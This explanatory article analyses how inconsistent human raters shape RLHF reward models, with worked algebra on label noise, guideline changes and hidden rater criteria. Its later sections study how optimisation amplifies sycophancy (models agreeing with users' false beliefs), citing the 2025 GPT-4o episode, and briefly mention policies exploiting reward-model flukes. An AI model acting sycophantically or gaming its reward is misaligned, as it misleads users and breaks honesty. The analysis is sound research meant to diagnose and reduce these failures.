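# How inconsistent human review affects AI models trained or tested against it

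## How human judgments become training signals and test scores

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on human judgment in training and testing. In training, they adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of answers people have preferred. In testing, they compare its answers with scores or written criteria that people supplied. The people who compare, score or label answers are called raters, or in many papers annotators or labelers. Raters disagree with one another, change their minds and interpret the same instructions differently. A model trained on their judgments may reproduce some of these inconsistencies, lose others and exaggerate a few.

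Human raters still do this work in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the tasks crowd workers do for the company. But the exact balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### From a medical question to a stored label

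Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I took ibuprofen an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take paracetamol as well?" The model writes two answers. Answer A says briefly that most adults can take both if they keep to the dose on each packet. Answer B begins with a paragraph about kidney disease, stomach ulcers and blood thinners, recommends asking a pharmacist, and says yes only in its last line.

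A rater sees the question and both answers, and uses guidelines on what to reward and penalise to choose between them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the guidelines for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the final evaluations, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They could prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain", and the guidelines named medical advice as one. Under these rules, a rater who thinks answer A to a medical question is slightly riskier than answer B should pick B, even if A is much more helpful.

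The rater then records the choice in a format that varies by project. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs). Other projects ask raters how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that developers still tend to reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training on them. When several raters judge the same pair, developers usually take the majority vote, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

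Preference data is a collection of records, each containing a question, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. If three of four raters prefer answer B to answer A, the record lists B as chosen and A as rejected. This format leaves out the fourth rater's vote, how strongly the raters felt, and which version of the guidelines they were using.

### Three routes for the label

The best-known use of preference data is to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for each answer. Training pushes it to score the answer the rater preferred in each pair above the other one. The model that developers want to improve, called the policy, then answers a new set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters never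 see most of the answers that the reward model scores. If they often chose the more cautious of two medical answers, the reward model may learn to reward caution, or it may learn to reward something that tends to accompany caution, such as length.

Human judgments also serve as an answer key for AI judges, language models that score outputs in place of a person. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench uses rubrics, lists of criteria against which a grader marks an answer. For the headache question, a criterion might be that the answer tells the user to stay within the stated dose. Before relying on a model to apply such criteria, researchers can check its verdicts against those of doctors. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 6,200 physician grades. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.707. (F1 combines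 how many of a grader's verdicts are right with how many of the correct cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over "met" and "not met", and 1 is a perfect match.)

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the AI judge Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on HealthBench's checking set, while physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with colleagues who had graded the same answer. A seemingly mediocre score near 0.7 therefore reflects disagreement among the physicians as well as mistakes by the judge.

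On the third route, people write principles and a model does the comparing. Anthropic (2023) used this principle in its research: "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" A model applying it to the headache question would pick A or B, and its choice could go into the training data just as a rater's would. These labels are called AI feedback, and the set of principles is called a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists "rankings of possible responses" among the training data that Claude now constructs with the help of such a document. Human inconsistency can still affect this process, though in fewer ways. People choose the wording of the principles, and they often judge the result. Anthropic's 2023 figures for helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, came from crowd workers' comparisons.

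### Five kinds of inconsistency

The fourth rater, who preferred A, could have had very different reasons for that choice, but the majority vote produces the same stored label regardless.

The rater may have slipped, by clicking the wrong button or missing the line about blood thinners. Raters can find many of their own slips when asked to look again. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four raters label how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, explain each label, and later recheck their work. They found errors of their own on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). That rate is probably higher than in ordinary labelling, because the researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed.

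Alternatively, the rater may differ from the other three in a lasting way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people judging the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One labels it true on two separate occasions, while the other, who lacks the same medical expertise, labels it false both times. Lasting differences also appear in how often raters use each label, as *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found among the four VariErr raters.

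A rater can also contradict themselves, preferring A on Monday and B on Thursday. Sometimes one choice was a mistake. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from decades of survey research that people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Asking such a rater to recheck the label might just produce another answer, because there was no mistake to find.

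Changing the instructions can make labels contradict each other even when every rater follows them correctly. Ouyang and colleagues revised their guidelines as the project went on. They dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. More importantly, raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater comparing the same two outputs could therefore have correctly chosen one for training and the other for evaluation.

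Finally, people can interpret the same rubric or guideline differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. On the headache question, a rater looking for information would lean towards B, and one looking for something to act on would lean towards A.

Chew and colleagues put part of this into an equation. The label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

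$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the item being hard or ambiguous, $\rho_i$ is the rater's lasting tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever varied on the day, such as fatigue. Slips and self-contradictions belong in $\sigma$, and lasting differences between raters in $\rho$. A private reading of "helpful" would also end up in $\rho$, since it is just as stable, although the remedy is clearer wording and not a different rater. Changed instructions have no term of their own. They would shift many raters at once from a certain date, and an analyst who does not know the date could easily mistake the shift for something else.

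### Reasonable disagreement

It is also possible that no rater made a mistake. The fourth rater may have read both answers carefully, understood the guidelines, and decided that an adult with a headache deserves a plain reply, while the other three gave more weight to the few readers with kidney disease. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls plausible differences like this one "human label variation", arguing that "disagreement" suggests the views cannot all hold. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the rater gave it for an invalid reason. Better training or clearer guidelines can often prevent such errors. Differences that come from real ambiguity or from people's own outlooks will remain, and the paper argues that developers should not try to remove them.

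Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be legitimate. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of split votes in two datasets and found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Some of these disagreements are mostly about taste, such as whether shorter answers are better, and others are about values, such as how much risk to accept on a stranger's behalf.

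It is hard to tell whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because they interpret the question differently. If their values differ, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, it may make sense to build models that serve different users differently. If they only understand "helpful" in different ways, the developer should fix the question. Both causes produce the same three-to-one split, and raters will repeat their answers in either case, so someone has to find out how they understood the criterion instead of asking the question again.

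### Agreement, reliability and validity

The simplest way to measure consistency is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck, and they will do so often when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

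Suppose two raters each check the same 100 medical answers, each mark 10 as harmful, and agree on 86 of the 100. The counts must then be:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 3 | 7 |
| Rater 1: not harmful | 7 | 83 |

If both raters had assigned their ten "harmful" marks at random, they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "not harmful" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Despite their 86% agreement rate, the raters agreed on only three of the 17 answers that at least one of them flagged, and those 17 are the ones that matter for training a model to avoid harmful medical advice.

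Percentage agreement and kappa can rank two pairs of raters in opposite orders. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a review of research from Nigeria, the two main reviewers agreed on 82% of the titles and abstracts they screened, with a kappa of 0.50. They agreed less often than the imaginary raters above, but their kappa was more than twice as high because they would have agreed less often by chance (about 64% of the time, working backwards from the formula).

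Neither figure is available unless at least two people label the same items. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that once a project has established agreement on a shared batch, each rater may then label separate items, which saves time and money. If the raters start to judge items differently after that, nobody can detect it from the data.

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how closely repeated ratings match, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is separate, and is how well the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. If all four raters compared many pairs of answers, with the longer answer sometimes first and sometimes second, they might always choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. Any two of them would then have a kappa of 1, but their ratings would measure length. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater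 who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do well on any test that repeats old items. High agreement limits random error, which is unrelated to the answer and tends to cancel out over many ratings. It does not limit systematic error, which shifts ratings in the same direction for some kind of question, answer, rater or period.

### What "amplified" can mean

The claim that a model amplifies its raters' flaws can mean that the model copies the flaws, applies them more widely or shows them more strongly than the raters do. Each meaning needs different evidence. Suppose, for example, that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time.

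The model might copy this tendency and also favour the longer answer about 60% of the time. Lambert warns that biases in preference data can easily pass to the final model, and gives the example of raters who are swayed too much by how an answer opens. To show that the model copied the tendency from the ratings, researchers need to measure it in both the ratings and the model on similar questions. They also need a comparison model that was not trained on the biased labels, since the tendency could have come from text the model learned from earlier.

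The rate could also stay at 60% while the number of cases grows. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scored 256,000 answers for each policy that no human had rated. Testing can expand in a similar way. After the check against 6,200 physician grades, *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 rubric criteria to 3,474 of Google's answers. Besides counting cases, researchers must show that the flaw persists on questions unlike those the raters saw, because a reward model that gives longer medical answers higher scores might not do the same for computer code.

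Lastly, the model might show the flaw more strongly than the raters did, and favour the longer answer 90% of the time. To show this, researchers would have to measure the raters and the model on the same items. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They trained a reward model on the combined scores. Where raters agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. Where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points, so the model treated contested choices as nearly as clear-cut as agreed ones. Showing the same effect in a policy would require examining the answers it writes.

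## When rating errors cancel out and when training magnifies them

In RLHF, fitting the reward model averages over many ratings, so some rating errors cancel out. Optimising the policy against the reward model's scores can then turn a slight bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. Some algebra shows which errors remain after fitting and how much optimisation magnifies them.

### From choices to scores

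Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% preference for A, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the score difference is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, known as the log-odds. For an 80% preference, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

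Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives the penalty for each comparison as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gives A an 80% chance of being chosen, the penalty is 0.22 when the rater picks A and 1.61 when the rater picks B. If raters split 80–20 in favor of A, no other prediction has a lower average penalty. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the split among the raters, whatever caused it.

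*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that this formula assumes every answer has a fixed true value, each rater perceives that value plus a personal error, and the difference between a rater's errors on two answers follows the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, for every pair. Raters can disagree under these assumptions, but they can't all be biased in the same direction. Sun and colleagues also point out that raters usually compare a given pair only once. The averaging therefore happens across similar answers, and an error cancels out only if it is unrelated to what those answers have in common.

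### Random flips

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, but a faulty interface swaps 30% of their labels at random. A now wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the comparisons. In general, if the interface swaps a share $q$ of the labels, a preference $p$ becomes $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2q)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping 30% of labels shrinks every preference's distance from an even split to 40% of what it was. The score difference in the example falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above that the order reverses. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real reward models. As flips increased, the models' predictions moved towards 50%, but their accuracy held up well.

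Sun and colleagues note that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly for a developer to pick the best one. But finding the right order takes more ratings when raters agree less. If 80% of raters prefer the better answer, a majority of five will pick it 94% of the time. If only 62% prefer it, that falls to 72%, and the developer would need about 40 raters to reach 94%.

Unlike a faulty interface that flips labels at random, a tired rater might still get obvious cases right and make mistakes on close ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing every score difference by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature makes raters behave as though the two options were half as far apart in quality, so accuracy on a pair they used to label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Accuracy of 99% falls only to 91%, whereas flipping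 30% of labels at random would lower it to 70%. With either kind of error, raters still choose the better option more often than the worse one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how random labelling errors affect the gains from optimisation. In their theory, the most a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, whether the labels are noisy or perfect. They checked this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Noise changed 33.6% of the labels, and the same curve still fitted well, though slightly less closely. They suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. The noise was random by design, so the result doesn't cover raters who share a bias.

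### A guideline change halfway through

Now suppose that raters compare refusing a borderline request with answering it. For the first half of the project the guidelines stress caution, and raters prefer the refusal 90% of the time. Then the developer tells them to favour answering unless the danger is clear, and they prefer the refusal only 20% of the time. If the data doesn't record which guidelines applied, the reward model sees a single preference:

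$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

The score difference is 0.20 in favour of refusing. The old rule alone would have given 2.20, and the new one −1.39. The reward model therefore scores the two responses almost equally, even though both sets of guidelines were clear on the question. More ratings in the same proportions would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

The timing of the change determines which answer the model favours. If a share $w$ of the labels comes from the old guidelines, the pooled preference for refusal is $0.2 + 0.7w$, which passes 50% when $w$ is about 43%. A developer who changed the rule 40% of the way through would get a model that leans slightly towards answering, while changing it at the halfway point would produce a model that leans towards refusing, against the current guidelines.

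The outcome is different if each batch covered its own topic, for example if the first half was all medical questions and the second half all legal ones. A flexible reward model can tell the topics apart from the prompt, so it would learn a 90% preference for refusal on medical questions and a 20% preference on legal ones. The average across the dataset would still be 55%, but that figure would describe neither topic. A model trained with this reward model would refuse borderline medical requests and answer borderline legal ones, which someone might easily mistake for a deliberate policy. If the topics and batches only partly overlapped, the effect would be weaker. For example, if 80% of the medical labels came from the old guidelines, the medical preference for refusal would be 76%.

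Recording when each label was made allows a partial remedy. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time and gives older comparisons exponentially less weight in training. If the new labels in the first example counted three times as much as the old ones, the pooled preference for refusal would fall from 55% to 37.5%. This wouldn't help with the medical and legal batches, because all the medical labels are old and there are no newer ones to outweigh them.

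A guideline change is one example of a shift that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to raters working under stress, who might come to favour emotionally validating answers. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters under stress, and stress shifts their preferences by $\delta$, the pooled preference shifts by $f\delta$. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a pooled preference of 50% becomes 53%, no matter how many raters take part.

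Shared conditions can also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much independent information as 48. This loss of information makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

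### Raters who use different criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the date of a guideline change, who the rater is, or what the rater takes "helpful" to mean. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each one wins.

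This can produce a ranking that most raters would reject. Suppose the earlier headache question has a third answer, C, that only tells the user to ask a pharmacist, in addition to the brief answer A and the cautious answer B. Suppose also that 60% of raters judge by how easy the answer is to act on and rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% judge by safety and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
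|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief yes | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: yes, with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: ask a pharmacist | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first.

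Random flips don't cause this problem. If 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the averages in the table would become 54%, 58% and 38%, and their ranking wouldn't change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result: if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. The proof no longer applies if some answers divide raters more than others.

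Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot that could include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of its users come from high-income families and lose 1 point of value each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Including the information is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. They prove that even with unlimited data, every algorithm that uses only comparisons will misrank answers by average value for some set of raters.

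The Borda result needs strong assumptions. Every pair of answers must be equally likely to be compared, the data must be unlimited, and the reward model must be free to give any answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that the hidden context fully determines each rater's choice, so a rater who barely prefers A picks it as reliably as one who strongly prefers it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop that last assumption and let each rater follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Raters with stronger preferences then choose more consistently. High-income students who hardly mind the grant information might choose to include it 45% of the time, and low-income students 98% of the time. The pooled preference would be about 56% in favour of including it, so here some randomness in individual choices helps the minority.

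Pooling can still produce a policy that serves users badly in this model. Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" who may resemble none of the real ones. They divide the best average value any policy could give users by the average value the trained policy gives them. For standard RLHF, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply raters' choices follow their preferences. It can grow exponentially when training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, as it normally does. If the two answers in each comparison are chosen in a correlated way, the ratio has no upper limit. These worst-case results don't show how much value users lose with a typical dataset.

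Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real preference data from Anthropic, in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, the helpfulness model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the pooled model 25.1%. The pooled model was therefore much less safe on these prompts than the harmlessness model, but it matched raters' views of helpfulness 68.2% of the time, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

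The researchers then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the raters' criteria conflict, and training the models didn't require information about which criterion lay behind each label. When the researchers used the low end of each answer's range as its score, one version ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by just two points, to 66.2%.

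### How optimisation magnifies a small lean

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how optimising a policy against a biased reward model affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. The policy can agree with this mistake or correct it.

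Developers usually want a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, the version they started with. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For a policy that could take any form, the best trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

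Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $s$ is the optimisation strength, which is higher when the developer penalises distance from the base model less. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shifts the base model's probabilities towards answers with high reward. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by 2.7 at strength 1 and by 55 at strength 4.

Shapira and colleagues use this to find the change in any behaviour $g$, such as agreeing with the user's error:

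$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{s r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when the base model's agreeing answers have larger weights, $e^{sr}$, on average than its other answers. Optimisation makes agreement more common if the covariance is positive and rarer if it is negative. At low optimisation strengths, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

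When each answer either agrees or corrects, the result is easiest to read as odds:

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. This gives it a score advantage of 0.49, or about 0.5. Suppose also that every agreeing answer has this same advantage, and that the base model agrees with the user's error 20% of the time, so that the old odds are 0.25. At strength 1 the new odds are 0.25 × $e^{0.5}$ = 0.41, which means the policy agrees 29% of the time. At strength 4 they are 0.25 × $e^{2}$ = 1.85, or 65%.

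| Optimisation strength | Agreement if raters favour agreeing answers 62% of the time | Agreement if raters favour corrections 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |
| 8 | 93% | under 1% |

The last column could describe raters who favour corrections 80% of the time and have 30% of their labels flipped at random. The flips reduce that preference to 62%. Optimisation still moves the policy in the right direction, and stronger optimisation can make up for the weaker signal. But optimisation magnifies the 62% lean towards agreement just as readily, because the calculation uses only the scores, not the reasons behind them.

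If the base model agreed half of the time, strength 1 would give a policy that agrees 62% of the time, exactly as often as the raters prefer agreement. Anything above strength 1 would exaggerate the raters' lean, and at strength 4 the policy would agree 88% of the time. Even very small leans can grow this way. The shift from 50% to 53% that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe gives a score difference of only 0.12, but at strength 10 it would turn an even split into 77%.

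The effect also depends on the base model. Shapira and colleagues note that it nearly disappears when the base model is confident of the facts and almost never agrees with the error. This is true of the absolute change, but the relative growth is larger. A base model that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at strength 4, which could still mean many wrong answers in a product with many users.

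Developers can also use a reward model without further training by drawing $N$ answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$N$. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method, in which an answer's weight depends on its rank among the base model's answers, not on its score. If every agreeing answer scored higher than every correcting one, by any margin, a base model that agrees 20% of the time would return an agreeing answer 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen. This result is exact for best-of-$N$, whereas real training only approximates the tilted policy.

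### From the raters' lean to the reward gap

These calculations take the reward model as given. To trace its bias to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's error and the other corrects it. They convert the raters' preference for each pair into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers.

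The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win isn't enough to show whether training will increase agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement, and an audit that reported only the 54% would wrongly imply an increase.

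Real preferences never fit the formula exactly, and a small mismatch can remove the guarantee. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus an allowance for the reward model's errors on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.33. A 62% preference, which has log-odds of 0.49, is then enough to guarantee a positive gap. If the predictions are off by 5 points, the allowance is 0.56, so the gap might still be positive, but someone would have to measure it.

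Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor answers that agree with the user because those answers feel more supportive, or because some raters share the user's misconception. From the second explanation, they conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive reward gaps are by adding user pressure to factual questions from existing benchmarks. The user either suggested an answer or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had replied. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first, and three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three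 reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" prompts.

They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. Using best-of-$N$ with a different base model, they found that agreement rose with $N$ on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its 2025 GPT-4o update to putting too much weight on short-term user preferences, which fits the same pattern.

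The best-of-$N$ result is good evidence for the second step, from reward to behaviour. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because Shapira and colleagues never measured the raters' own bias toward agreement on these prompts. The reward models could have learned to favour agreement from something else in their training. The agreeing and correcting answers were also generated with different instructions, without controls for length or for how positive they sounded, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly, such as one about the model's favourite colour, which leaves no factual error to correct.

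The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, while the companies behind the leading chatbots often use much larger ones. The 30–40% figure therefore shows that positive gaps are common in public reward models, but it is not an estimate for any current product.

### When optimisation reduces a flaw

The same figure means the reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, even when the user pushed for the wrong answer. More optimisation reduced sycophancy on those prompts, as in the last column of the table above. A dataset can contain many sycophantic choices and still train a less sycophantic model, as long as the raters favour corrections overall.

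The direction of the change in sycophancy can also reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case where all agreeing answers score 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 5, and the base model agrees 20% of the time. Agreement rises to 27% at strength 0.5, then falls to about 21% at strength 1 and below 1% at strength 2, because the few excellent corrections now dominate. If raters instead give a few sycophantic answers very high scores, a test at low strength might show a policy becoming more accurate, even though stronger optimisation would make it more sycophantic than the base model.

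Developers could try to block the effect by changing the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops agreement with errors from rising above the base model's level. In the worked example, this change subtracts 0.5 from the score of every agreeing answer, which cancels the raters' lean towards agreement and leaves agreement at 20%. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a strongly optimised policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

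Limiting optimisation strength is useful even when raters share no bias. Every reward model learns from finite data, so some of its high scores are flukes, and a policy optimised hard enough will exploit them. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence developers allow from the base model should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the safe divergence.

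## How consistent human raters are when they are tested

The most direct way to test a rater's consistency is to ask for the same judgment twice. Developers rarely do this, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children).

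### Scoring the same answer again

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then paired prompts that the same rater had scored if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical texts have a similarity of 1). They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of these differences.

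| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 23.7 points | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 16.3 points | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest must differ by at least 59 on average to produce an overall average of 23.7. An appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, which fits the last two columns better. The paper doesn't explain why the two rates differ so much.

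Neither rate measures how often raters contradict themselves, because the paired answers didn't have to be the same. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 contained identical answers. In nearly all the others, the rater had scored two different answers to the same prompt and may have liked one better.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache 89 and later 15. The average difference was 35 points. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers had already discarded every repeat with a difference below 15 points.

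They also sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. In 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. They attributed four cases to confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. In the last case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view.

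This sorting relies heavily on the researchers' judgment. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so, as expected, they classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some of these inconsistent ratings have other possible explanations. One rater gave 100 and 50 to the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." PRISM's raters scored answers as part of a conversation, and the advice before that reply may have been better the first time.

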